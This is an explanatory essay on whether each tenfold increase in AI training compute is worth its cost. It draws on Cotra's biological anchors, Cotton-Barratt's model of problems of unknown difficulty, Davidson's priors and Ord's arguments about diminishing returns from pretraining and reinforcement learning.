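# The expected payoff of each tenfold increase in AI training compute

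## Training compute and how much transformative AI might need

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that computers perform to produce one artificial intelligence (AI) model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers stored with a movable decimal point. The training compute of the largest models grew about ten-billion-fold between 2010 and 2022, according to *Grokking bioanchors*, an explainer from the research institute Epoch AI. Developers spent ever larger sums on this growth because models kept getting better in a fairly regular way as they grew and trained on more data. How much further it makes sense to go depends on how much training compute a model would need to change the world economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. Nobody knows that amount, but whoever funds the next model still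 has to choose its size.

A training run is the computation that produces one model. The model is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the network examples, compares its output with the right answer and adjusts the parameters slightly, repeating this millions of times. The training run doesn't include earlier experiments, serving customers afterwards or building the data centre. FLOP also differs from FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip (or a brain) works.

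Training compute figures are so large that people in this field count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Going from 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros) to 10^26 is one tenfold step. At a fixed price per operation, a 10^28 FLOP run costs 100 times as much as a 10^26 FLOP run, or $100 billion rather than $1 billion. Chips get cheaper over the years, so a tenfold increase in compute takes less than a tenfold increase in spending if it is spread over time.

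Algorithms also improve. If new methods halve the arithmetic needed for a given result, a run of 10^26 FLOP with the new methods achieves as much as a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP with the old ones. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for these improvements, so that runs from different years can be compared.

Transformative AI means AI that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview by Filan (2021), Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, quantified this as economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. The definition deliberately leaves open how the software works. To get something she could estimate, Cotra narrowed it to a single trained model that would bring about such a change if people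 ran many copies of it everywhere. Transformative AI might come sooner than that estimate, through a collection of specialised systems, or later, if suitable training data ran short.

### The biological anchors

No transformative model exists yet, so nobody can measure how much compute it took to train one. Because the human brain is a working example of general intelligence, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used several quantities from biology as starting points, or anchors, and adjusted each for the state of machine learning in 2020. The result is a requirement distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible amounts of training compute, assuming researchers have only 2020 algorithms and a few years to work with them.

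Three of her six hypotheses share one chain of reasoning. It starts from an estimate of about 10^15 FLOP per second for the brain, on the argument that each synapse (a connection between nerve cells) fires about once a second and does the work of one to ten FLOP when it fires. Human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones, as cameras are next to eyes, so Cotra guessed that a transformative model would need ten times as much: 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, meaning the time in which the model gets through as much material as a person handles in one second. Neural networks have a fairly stable ratio of operations to parameters, which gave her about 3 × 10^14 parameters. How much data it takes to set that many parameters she drew from scaling laws, the measured regularities that link a model's size to its appetite for data. The whole calculation fits in one line:

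training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. K and α come from the scaling laws, with α near 0.8, and K × P^α is roughly 10^13 data points. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds the model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well.

Without H, the product is about 10^29 FLOP, but H varies widely between tasks. A language model that predicts the next word gets feedback within a second. A program that plays StarCraft, a strategy video game, gets feedback on whether it won after about ten minutes, and in evolution an animal had to live for years before it did or did not reproduce. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and split it into three hypotheses, each covering three orders of magnitude: a short horizon of up to 17 minutes, a medium one of up to about 12 days and a long one of up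 to 32 years. Multiplying the middle values gives totals three to thirty times lower than her published medians, probably because she multiplied whole distributions rather than their midpoints.

The lifetime hypothesis sets training compute equal to what a human brain performs in the billion seconds a person takes to reach full productivity, so it needs no estimate of model size. At 10^15 FLOP per second, that comes to 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised the median by three orders of magnitude, partly because existing models need far more experience than a person does. She put the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, at 10,000 human lifetimes. At the other end, the evolution hypothesis counts the computation of every nervous system among our ancestors since the first neurons. She estimated this at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP per second, which comes to 10^41 FLOP over 1.2 billion years. The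 genome hypothesis lies in between. It keeps the brain-sized computation and the long horizon but assumes the model has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million.

Cotra attached these medians and weights to the hypotheses, the weight being her probability that a hypothesis describes the cheapest method that would work:

| Hypothesis | Median requirement, 2020 algorithms | Weight |
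|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |
| More than any of these | no estimate | 10% |

The three hypotheses that require the least compute together receive 35% of the probability, and the medium-horizon hypothesis receives another 30%, so the median falls within the medium-horizon curve. When the spread of the other curves is included, the median is near 10^35 FLOP.

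The medians alone span thirteen orders of magnitude, and each has a wide distribution around it. In the conversation with Filan, Cotra put the full range at about 22 orders of magnitude. The width of this range is the feature of her work that matters most to someone deciding how much to spend on compute. If a probability of about 90% is spread over some twenty tenfold increases, the average increase gets only about 4 or 5 percentage points, though some may get more than others.

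Cotra reduced the probability at the low end of the compute range, where actual training runs take place. The largest training run of 2019, AlphaStar's, used about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. Cotra argued that if this were enough to train a transformative model, some company would already have built one. She therefore set the probability below 10^23 FLOP to zero and applied a discount above it that faded out by 10^27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime curve and 10% of the short-horizon one. She told Filan that people who expect transformative AI within a few years objected that she was trusting markets too much and all but ruling out their view in advance. The correction also needs repeating, because every larger run since 2020 that did not produce transformative AI has eliminated a little more of the range.

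The other choice was the weights themselves, which Cotra described as the most subjective part of the exercise and the part that drew nearly all the criticism. When she gave every hypothesis the same weight as a check, the chance of transformative AI within thirty years hardly changed, but the chances within five and ten years were quite different. The distribution is therefore least sensitive to the weights in the middle and most sensitive at the near end. A company deciding on its next training run cares about the near end and very little about whether the evolution hypothesis deserves 10% or 15%. Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, has argued that far more of the probability belongs at the near end.

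Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, offered a rival estimate that doesn't rely on biology. They objected that Cotra's model has many free variables and makes no predictions about intermediate milestones, so it can't be checked against the past. They assumed that a model is at least as competent as a person if an expert cannot tell its output from that person's. They then used scaling laws to calculate how much compute it takes before the expert has to read a blog post, a scientific paper or a whole book to tell that a machine wrote it. This gives an upper bound, since a model can be very good at a task without imitating anybody. Their probability curve was also very wide, and it put enough probability on runs below 10^25 FLOP, a size that developers had already reached, that they had to make the same kind of correction as Cotra.

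### What a run costs, and where the frontier stands

AlphaStar's figures imply a price of about 10^17 FLOP per dollar. At that price, a run of 10^35 FLOP would have cost 10^18 dollars, or a million trillion. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky estimated roughly the same cost for a brain-scale training run as of 2021 and noted that it is vastly more than all the wealth in the world. Such a run can become affordable only if chips get cheaper, algorithms improve and someone is willing to spend far more.

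Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that this figure would then double every two years, a tenfold increase every six or seven years. It would level off at 1% of the yearly gross domestic product (GDP) of the largest economy. She based that ceiling on government megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which suggest that a state can devote around 0.75% of GDP to one goal for about four years. Since transformative AI would be worth more, she allowed 1% for five years, or 5% of a year's GDP in total. She also assumed that the whole project costs five times as much as its final run, so the run could cost 1% of a year's GDP.

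The ceiling therefore applies to a single training run. By her own calculation, the whole project costs several times more than the run, because it includes experiments, failed attempts and salaries. The industry also invests in more than one project. Companies buy chips to serve customers, and they use the same data centre for one model after another. Total capital spending on AI can pass 1% of GDP while every single run stays far below that level, so high industry spending does not show that tenfold increases in training compute have run out.

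In a conversation with Filan, Cotra used a slower doubling time of two and a half years, so that spending reaches its ceiling of roughly a trillion dollars around 2050. Doubling every year would bring that forward to about 2035. Critics had told her that a trillion-dollar run was out of the question, while others had said it was far less than it would be rational to spend on a technology that valuable. Her assumption describes what people would pay if they believed they had a good chance at something extraordinary. When she immediately raised the largest affordable run from $1 billion to $100 billion, two tenfold steps, the model's probability of transformative AI within five years rose from 3% to 10%.

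Actual training runs have grown roughly as fast as Cotra expected. Epoch AI puts Google's language model PaLM at about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Outside estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, are around 2 × 10^25, and the largest run of 2025 with a published estimate used about 5 × 10^26. Cotra assumed a 2025 price of 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, at which her $1 billion buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP, close to that estimate. At the same price the 2025 run would have cost about $1.25 billion, though this is a conversion, not a reported cost. There seem to be no comparably reliable public estimates for the closed models of 2026. Their developers may well have used more than 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but outsiders can only guess how much more.

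If better algorithms halve compute requirements every two to three years, as Cotra supposed, then counting the progress since 2020 raises the 2025 figure to perhaps 2 × 10^27 in effective compute. Her median is still almost eight tenfold steps away. Raising spending from $1 billion to $1 trillion per run could supply about three of those steps, and cheaper chips and better algorithms would have to supply the rest. The requirement may be well below the median, in which case one of the next few runs would be enough. But each step in spending costs ten times as much as the last, and nobody knows which one will work. If each has only a modest chance, it is unclear how many are worth paying for.

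## How a wide range of requirements sets the payoff of each tenfold step

Whether to pay for another tenfold step depends on its chance of success, the value of success and the price. People who disagree about AI spending combine these numbers in much the same way but mostly disagree about how large they are. The method comes from the more general question of how much to spend on a problem when nobody knows how hard it is.

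### The threshold model

Owen Cotton-Barratt took up that question in 2014 in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, an essay for the Global Priorities Project. His examples included building an economical fusion reactor, settling the Goldbach conjecture about prime numbers and producing machine superintelligence. He modeled each problem as having a threshold, D, below which spending achieves nothing and at which the problem is completely solved. Nobody knows D in advance, so the chance of having reached it rises gradually with spending.

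For AI, D is the cost of the smallest training run that would produce transformative AI. If compute prices are constant, ten times the spending buys ten times the FLOP. In practice, prices fall, which gives spenders a reason to wait.

Someone who knows nothing about the scale of D has no reason to think it lies between $1 billion and $10 billion rather than between $10 billion and $100 billion, so they should give every tenfold range the same probability. On a logarithmic scale, that belief is a flat line. Nobody is quite so ignorant in practice, but Cotton-Barratt argues that the flat line still works as an approximation when uncertainty is great. A very uncertain person's beliefs form a broad, smooth curve, usually with a single hump, which is nearly flat over any short stretch. His test for this kind of problem is that no tenfold range, from X to 10X, holds more than 30% of the probability,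 which requires beliefs spread over more than three tenfold steps. Cotra's average of 4 or 5 percentage points per tenfold step in compute is far below that limit.

The line can't stay flat forever, because infinitely many equal probabilities don't add up to 100%. Cotton-Barratt therefore cut it off at x, the lowest spending that could plausibly solve the problem, and at y, the highest that it could plausibly need. The result is a box, and he judged that over the central range it is rarely wrong by much more than a factor of two. The chance of success by the time spending reaches z is the share of the box below z:

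chance of success by z = log(z/x) / log(y/x)

For instance, if x is $1 billion and y is $10 trillion, the box is four tenfold steps wide, and a spender who reaches $100 billion has covered half of it.

If spending reaches z without success, the part of the box below z drops out and the rest scales up to fill 100%. The chance that one more dollar succeeds is then

1 / (z × (ln y − ln z))

where ln is the natural logarithm. Most of the effect comes from the z at the front. After $10 billion, an extra dollar has roughly a tenth of the chance it had after $1 billion, because the bracket changes only slowly. But the next tenfold step also contains ten times as many dollars, so the whole step has about the same chance as the one before it. If n tenfold steps are left in the box, the next one has a chance of exactly 1/n. If it fails, the one after it has a chance of 1/(n − 1).

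### A worked example

Suppose that transformative AI would be worth $10 trillion to whoever pays for it, that the next run costs $10 billion, and that the requirement is equally likely to fall in any of the next ten tenfold steps in spending. That starting cost is realistic enough, since the largest run of 2025 with a published estimate comes to a little over $1 billion at Cotra's prices. Suppose also that the spender is risk-neutral, and so values a one-in-ten chance of $10 trillion at $1 trillion.

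The most this spender should pay for a run is its break-even cost, which is the run's chance of success times the prize. The run's marginal return is its expected gain divided by its cost.

| Cost of the run | Chance, if all earlier runs failed | Break-even cost | Marginal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1/10 | $1 trillion | 100 |
| $100 billion | 1/9 | $1.11 trillion | 11 |
| $1 trillion | 1/8 | $1.25 trillion | 1.25 |
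| $10 trillion | 1/7 | $1.43 trillion | 0.14 |

The spender should stop after the $1 trillion run. Each failure slightly raises the next run's chance of success, so the break-even cost rises from $1 trillion to $1.43 trillion, while the price of a run rises a thousandfold.

The three runs together have a 30% chance of success, worth $3 trillion in expectation. The spender pays $10 billion for certain, $100 billion with a probability of 90% and $1 trillion with a probability of 80%, for an expected total of $900 billion. The three runs together return about 3.3 times their expected cost, but the last run returns only 1.25 times its cost.

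A good average return can hide a run that isn't worth its cost. Suppose the $1 trillion run fails and the spender tries again with $2 trillion. The new run tests only the range between $1 trillion and $2 trillion, about three-tenths of a tenfold step, so it has roughly a 4% chance of success and an expected return of about 21 cents on the dollar. The average return over all four runs would still be $1.40 on the dollar, so the programme as a whole would look profitable.

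Training runs don't have to grow in tenfold steps. If the $10 billion and $100 billion runs fail, the next run with the highest expected profit costs about $540 billion. It has a 9% chance of success and an expected profit of about $375 billion, compared with $250 billion for a $1 trillion run. The $540 billion is the prize divided by ln(y/z), where z is the size of the last failed run.

Cotton-Barratt arrived at the same expression from another direction in a follow-up essay. He supposed that a solution yields a benefit B every year and that money earns interest at a rate i, and asked when a dollar of research is worth more today than in a year's time. Total spending should rise until it reaches

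z = k × B / i, with k = p / ln(y/z)

where p is the chance of success by the time spending reaches y. A permanent benefit of B a year is worth B/i today, so this is again a chance multiplied by a prize. At 3% interest, a $10 trillion prize is the same thing as $300 billion a year. For a problem with at least an even chance of yielding before spending has grown a thousandfold, he calculated that total spending to date should be about twice one year's benefit.

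In seven cases out of ten, the spender in the example loses $1.11 trillion. A risk-neutral spender would accept this risk, but one whom the loss would ruin should stop earlier. Returns are smooth only in expectation, because there is one prize. Cotton-Barratt argued that a whole research field can also show smooth returns in hindsight. If the field has many problems whose difficulty is unrelated to their value, each tenfold range of difficulty contains about as much benefit as the next, so each doubling of resources yields about the same benefit. He excluded fields in which one discovery is worth far more than the next largest. That excludes a training run whose only payoff is transformative AI, but may not exclude one that also earns money from ordinary products.

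### Chances that rise, hold steady or fall

Under a box-shaped distribution, each failure makes the next step more likely to succeed, because the same total probability is spread over fewer remaining steps. This result depends on assuming a firm upper limit, which other reasonable ways of representing ignorance do not.

One alternative is a power law, a curve in which the probability of each successive tenfold range shrinks by a constant factor. If z has gone by without success, what remains is a Pareto distribution, a curve with a long tail whose thickness depends on a single number, α. One more dollar then has a chance of α/z. The next tenfold step has a chance of

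1 − 10^(−α)

however many steps have failed already. An α of 0.046 gives 10% per step, 0.3 gives 50% and 1 gives 90%.

Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen had argued for a Pareto distribution in a working paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to MIRI's *New Paper*, a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, they applied it to an event nearer than AGI, the point when people will have a clear idea of how much more progress AGI needs. Cotton-Barratt had two reservations about using the distribution for difficulty. It implies a real chance of success at any minute, even when everyone can see that the solution isn't close, and it implies that the problem is certainly solvable. When a reader asked whether any set of solved problems had followed a Pareto curve, he replied that he hadn't really been defending it and referred to Fallenstein and Mennen. He also thought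 it was easier to judge how high the requirement might plausibly be than to judge α.

The estimated chance of success can also fall with each failed step. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson's 2021 report on when AGI might arrive, treats every 1% increase in the largest training run as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success, so each failure is evidence that the chance is low. On his preferred setting, if the first trial has an estimated chance of 1/N, the estimate after n failures is 1/(N + n). The same pattern holds for tenfold steps, so an estimate that starts at 1/10 falls to 1/11 after one failed step and 1/12 after two.

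With the same $10 trillion prize and the same first chance of 10%, the three shapes give these marginal returns:

| Cost of the run | Rising chance (box) | Constant chance (Pareto) | Falling chance (Davidson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| $100 billion | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| $1 trillion | 1.25 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| $10 trillion | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The $1 trillion run is worth modestly more than it costs, about the same, or modestly less, depending on the shape of the distribution. All three shapes lead to the same conclusions about cheaper and more expensive runs. Davidson thought it unlikely that another reasonable distribution would change his forecast by more than a factor of two, and the spread here is smaller than that. He recommended the box-shaped distribution for anyone who is nearly sure that AGI will have arrived by some upper limit, because his framework handles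 such limits badly.

### What moves the stopping point

The number of tenfold steps in spending that are worth buying beyond the next run is roughly

log10 (chance × prize / cost of the next run)

In the example, 10% of $10 trillion is $1 trillion, which is 100 times the $10 billion cost. A factor of 100 is two tenfold steps, so the spender buys the $10 billion run and two more, each costing ten times as much as the one before.

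A prize ten times larger justifies one more tenfold step. With a $100 trillion prize, the first four runs return 1,000, 111, 12.5 and 1.4 times their cost, and the fifth, which costs $100 trillion, returns 0.17 times its cost. A prize ten times smaller removes a step, which matters for anyone who pays for a run but can't keep all of the benefit. A company that expects to capture a tenth of a $10 trillion benefit has a prize of $1 trillion, so it should stop after the $100 billion run, even though society as a whole would gain from the next one.

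Halving the chance halves the break-even cost, and a factor of two is about a third of a tenfold step on a log scale. A spender who buys only in tenfold sizes will usually make the same runs after a shift that small, but will occasionally drop one. Here the spender drops the third run, because its break-even cost falls from $1.25 trillion to $625 billion.

Raising the chance of success from 10% to 100% justifies only one more tenfold step, because even a run that is certain to succeed is worth no more than the prize. The $10 billion run, at the low end of the cost range, is worth its cost unless its chance of success is below one in a thousand.

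Davidson's estimate is an example with a less convenient distribution. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. In the edition of his report that Open Philanthropy published, he placed the compute required for AGI between 10^21 FLOP, enough to run a human brain for two weeks, and 10^41 FLOP, Cotra's estimate for evolution. That range covers twenty tenfold steps, so an even spread gives each a 5% chance. Setting aside 20% for the possibility that AGI needs more compute than evolution did lowers this to 4%. Training runs up to 2020 had already covered 2.7 of the steps without producing AGI, which raised the chance for the next step to about 4.5%.

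Extending his calculation to the 2025 run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and ignoring better algorithms, gives a chance of about 5.2%. With a $10 trillion prize, runs of $10 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion have expected returns of 52, 5.5 and 0.58 times their cost. The $1 trillion run would therefore be expected to lose money, although less than doubling the prize would let it break even.

A mistake about the upper limit, y, matters little because the limit enters the calculation only through its logarithm. If the spender has set y a thousand times too low, thirteen steps are left instead of ten, the chance of success at the next step is 1/13 instead of 1/10, and the break-even cost drops by less than a quarter. By contrast, a thousandfold mistake about the prize would move the stopping point by three steps.

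Cotton-Barratt made the same point with nuclear fusion. He guessed at annual spending of $5 billion, benefits of $1,000 billion a year and an even chance of success by the time resources had grown a hundredfold. On those guesses, each extra dollar had an expected benefit of $22. If an even chance of success required a ten-thousandfold increase, the benefit would halve. He concluded that a problem's difficulty may matter less to its priority than the value of a solution and the amount already spent, provided that an easy solution is at least plausible.

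### Climbing, leaping and looking one step ahead

A spender willing to go as far as $1 trillion could skip the smaller runs. The single large run has the same 30% chance of success as working up through the smaller ones first, but it always costs $1 trillion, while working up costs $900 billion in expectation. Working up costs far less if either smaller run succeeds, and $110 billion more if neither does.

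Climbing saves little, and the saving depends on the chance of success at each step. A run that costs a tenth as much as the next one saves money on average only if its chance of success is above 10%. At Davidson's figure of about 5%, climbing through all three runs costs about as much as going straight to the $1 trillion run, and skipping only the $100 billion run would be cheaper than either. Climbing also lets a spender who becomes more pessimistic with each failure, as Davidson's would, decide against the $1 trillion run if the $100 billion run fails.

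So far the spender has checked only whether the next run covers its cost. This is enough whenever the return falls at every step, because if the next run is unprofitable, every later run has an even lower return, and together they can't make a profit. In a box the return always falls, because one failure can at most double the next chance (from 1/2 to 1) while the price goes up tenfold. If the chances stay constant or fall, the return drops faster still. Cotton-Barratt relied on a similar condition when he compared spending now with spending later. If the value of doing the research rises to a single peak over time, a funder needs to check only whether today is that peak.

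The rule fails when the probability of success is concentrated at larger runs. Suppose that runs of $10 billion and $100 billion have no chance of success and a $1 trillion run has a 30% chance. Someone who looks only one step ahead sees a return of zero and gives up. Going straight to $1 trillion would return $3 per dollar, and even someone who had to pay for the two smaller runs first would get back $2.70 per dollar. A step can return more per dollar than the one before it only if it is more than ten times as likely to succeed. Under Cotton-Barratt's 30% limit, the earlier step must then have a chance below 3%.

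He described two ways such bunching can arise. A task may combine a part of unknown difficulty with a predictable part that takes, say, 1,000 units, so all the probability lies above 1,000 and much of it may be just above. Or there may be a slow but reliable method that takes 100,000 units, and a quicker one may or may not exist. The probability is then spread thinly up to 100,000, with a spike there. Someone who thinks rerunning evolution would certainly produce transformative AI has a spike of this kind at 10^41 FLOP. At Cotra's 2025 price, that much compute would cost more than 10^23 dollars, so the spike has no bearing on what anyone should buy, whereas a cluster of probability just past $100 billion would matter a great deal.

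### When no amount of compute is enough

The box also assumes that some run in the range will work, but transformative AI may need an idea that no amount of compute can replace, at least with anything like current methods. Cotton-Barratt said that if a problem is solvable with probability p, work on it is worth p times what it would be worth if it were certain to be solvable.

In the worked example, setting aside 20% for "never" leaves 8% for each of the ten steps. The first three runs' chances of success fall to 8%, 8.7% and 9.5%, and their returns to 80, 8.7 and 0.95, so the spender now stops after the $100 billion run. The probability of "never" rises with each failure, from 20% to 21.7%, then 23.8%, then 26.3%. Cotton-Barratt thought that one could nearly always ignore this change and use today's best estimate. The example supports this, since leaving the probability at 20% would put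 the return on the $1 trillion run at 1.0 instead of 0.95.

The drift is much faster for someone who expected success soon. Take a spender who gives 20% to "never" and divides the other 80% equally among four steps. The first three steps have a 20%, 25% and 33% chance of success, each assuming the earlier ones failed. The spender therefore buys the $1 trillion run, which has an expected return of 3.3 times its cost. If that run fails, "never" rises to 50%, and the last step's 50% chance is too low to justify paying $10 trillion for a $10 trillion prize.

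Davidson found the same effect when he counted each year since 1956 as one trial and started with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible. When he set the first-year chance of AGI at one in a thousand, the failures up to 2020 raised that 20% to only 21%. When he set it at one in ten, they raised the 20% to 67%, and the probability of AGI by 2036 was about 6%, lower than with a first-year chance of one in fifty. He took this as a reason to distrust very high first-year chances.

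All of this assumes that a run that fails must have been too small. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026), an economic model of how people search for solutions, starts from the observation that failure may mean the problem is hard or the approach is wrong, so the searcher has to revise both beliefs at once. In this model, a searcher who knows the difficulty never goes back to an abandoned approach, but going back can make sense when the difficulty is unknown.

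A training run can likewise fail because it was too small or because its designers chose the wrong data or training method. Suppose each run that is large enough has an independent 50% chance of working. In the ten-step example, the three runs then have a 5%, 7.9% and 10% chance of success, and the $1 trillion run breaks even. The assumption matters more for what to do after the first failure. Moving up to $100 billion returns an expected 7.9 times the run's cost, while a second $10 billion run with a different method returns 26 times its cost, because the first run may have been large enough and failed for another reason.

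## The view that further scaling is not worth its rising cost

People who doubt that further scaling is worth its price say that each tenfold increase in compute costs about ten times as much as the last and adds about the same amount of ability. The pattern is the same as in the worked example, where each run cost ten times as much as the one before and had about the same chance of success, but here it describes ordinary progress in AI, well short of anything transformative. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, has set out this case at length, beginning with *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought.

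OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, with a chart of its scores on AIME, a competition for strong American high-school mathematicians. The scores rise in a straight line as compute grows, which OpenAI presented as good news. Ord noted that the compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. Computer scientists usually take that relationship as a sign of brute force, such as trying every possible solution in turn. The GPT series follows a similar pattern. GPT-2 took about 4 × 10^21 FLOP to train, GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23 and GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25, an increase of around 70 times with each model. Users could easily tell each model from the one before, but Ord thought that anyone who put in 70 times the resources would hope for at least that.

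Better algorithms don't change how steeply the compute needed rises from one level of ability to the next. Ord cited estimates that compute was growing fourfold a year while better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three, so effective compute grew about twelvefold. The threefold saving applies to every level of ability, so the next level still needs the same multiple of the current level's compute.

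Ord attributed early advocates' enthusiasm for scaling to the room they saw for spending to grow, and did not conclude that scaling had been a mistake. The largest experiments were then so cheap that a large company could still afford them if costs rose several thousandfold, and the possible benefits were enormous. Much of that room is now gone. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. That spending covers experiments and serving customers as well as training runs.

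### What a tenfold step does to prediction error

Most training compute has traditionally gone into pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Researchers score it by its loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss is better. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss L falls with compute C along a power law:

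L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, an 11% cut. Halving the loss takes twenty doublings of compute, about a millionfold increase. Ord defined accuracy as the inverse of the loss (1/L), so the compute required grows as the twentieth power of accuracy. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that developers had already halved the loss once, that the next halving would take another millionfold increase in compute, and that the one after that was "probably" out of reach.

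In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a more detailed formula, often called the Chinchilla law after the model they trained with it:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and the compute is about 6 × N × D. The constant 1.69 is a floor. Text is never fully predictable, so even a perfect predictor would have some loss. If a developer divides compute between N and D in the best way, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks in proportion to C^(−0.154). The two laws give these cuts for each tenfold step in compute:

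| Step in compute | Cut in total loss, 2020 law | Cut in total loss, 2022 law | Cut in the part above the floor, 2022 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP | 11% | 3.4% | 30% |
| 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP | 11% | 2.5% | 30% |
| 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP | 11% | 1.8% | 30% |

Ord thought the newer law made matters worse because total loss now falls more slowly than any power law, which is true of the table's third column. But no model can get below the floor, and each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the distance to it by 30%, so halving that distance takes about 90 times the compute rather than a million times. Nobody can measure the floor directly, though. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it from over 400 models, the largest of which had over 16 billion parameters, and every row of the table extrapolates beyond their experiments.

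A 2.5% cut in loss may also matter more than it sounds, because loss is an average per token and small differences build up over a long text. Going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP raises the typical probability of the right token from 15.8% to 16.5%. Over a passage of 1,000 tokens these gains multiply, so the larger model gives the passage about 10^20 times more probability. Barnett and Besiroglu measure competence by how much text an expert must read to tell a model from a person. This amount depends on the same accumulation and is roughly inversely proportional to the distance between the model's loss and its floor, so each tenfold increase in compute raises it by about 42%.

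Something similar happens when a model has to get many things right in a row. If a task has 100 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it finishes the task 37% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it finishes 61% of the time. Ord himself proposed a model of this kind for AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. He summarised it in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), a question-and-answer session with Toby Tremlett. In Ord's model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, with minutes measured by how long the task would take a person. Halving that chance doubles the length of task that the agent can finish half the time. He has since pointed readers to an analysis by Gus Hamilton, which found that the failure rate falls as a task goes on, so the doubling is only approximate.

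Loss can also fall without anybody noticing an improvement. Ord's example is a model that has read Wikipedia and then trains on an unlimited supply of nursery rhymes. Its predictions keep getting better on average, but it doesn't become more useful. He suspects that something milder is happening to real models, because those at GPT-4's level have already trained on most of the books ever written and the remaining text is largely of lower quality. He is therefore neutral on whether the official scaling laws will continue to hold. He claims that adding chips is producing less and less practical ability, which could be true even if loss keeps falling exactly on trend.

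### Ord's exchange rate between training and thinking

Since late 2024, developers have put more of their compute into a second stage of training. In this stage, a pre-trained model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and reinforcement learning (RL) strengthens whatever led to right answers. The model learns to write out long chains of reasoning before it answers. Longer chains take more compute each time somebody uses the model, which is called inference.

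Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares RL training with inference using OpenAI's own charts. The o1 chart has a panel for each, covering roughly a hundredfold range of compute, though OpenAI had removed the numbers from the axes. With 100 times more inference, the AIME score rose from about 20% to about 80%. With 100 times more RL, it rose from about 33% to about 66%. Each tenfold increase therefore added about 30 points for inference and 16 or 17 for RL. Because the gain from RL is about half as large, matching a hundredfold increase in inference takes 10,000 times more RL, and a tenfold increase in RL raises the score about as much as a threefold increase in inference.

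Ord then looked for the same ratio in later models. OpenAI's training curve for o3, the successor to o1, covers four tenfold steps of RL, and the score rises from about 26% to 88%, or 15 to 16 points a step. o3 had about ten times as much RL as o1, and charts of score against answer length show that o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match it. o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on SWE-bench, a test of repairing software, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. This would fit Ord's ratio if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3, but OpenAI hasn't published that figure, so the comparison doesn't confirm the ratio.

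To compare RL with pre-training, Ord used earlier estimates that 100 times more pre-training compute, the usual increase from one GPT generation to the next, gives about the same gain as 1,000 times more inference. By his ratio, achieving that gain through RL would take a millionfold increase in RL compute. On these estimates, a tenfold increase in RL compute is worth only a third as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute.

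In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Ord attributed the poor return to how little information the training signal contains. In pre-training, a model gets a correction for every token, whereas in RL it may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right. He wrote that this cuts what a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to a million.

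Scaling up RL has nevertheless been good value, because spending on it started so low. If RL costs 1% as much as pre-training, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that by nearly ten. Ord took a chart from the July 2025 launch of Grok 4 as a sign that its developer, Elon Musk's xAI, had reached that point.

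Suppose a developer's last training run cost $1 billion, half of it for RL. Ten times more RL would bring the cost to $5.5 billion, an extra $4.5 billion. The developer could get the same gain by letting the existing model think about three times as long, which would roughly triple the cost of serving customers. The larger training run is cheaper only if the developer would otherwise spend more than about $2 billion on serving that model over its lifetime. The next tenfold increase in RL would add $45 billion to the cost of training and would be cheaper only if serving costs exceeded about $21 billion. Large developers already spend more on running their models than on training them, so the first increase may well be worth its cost, but the second is much harder to justify.

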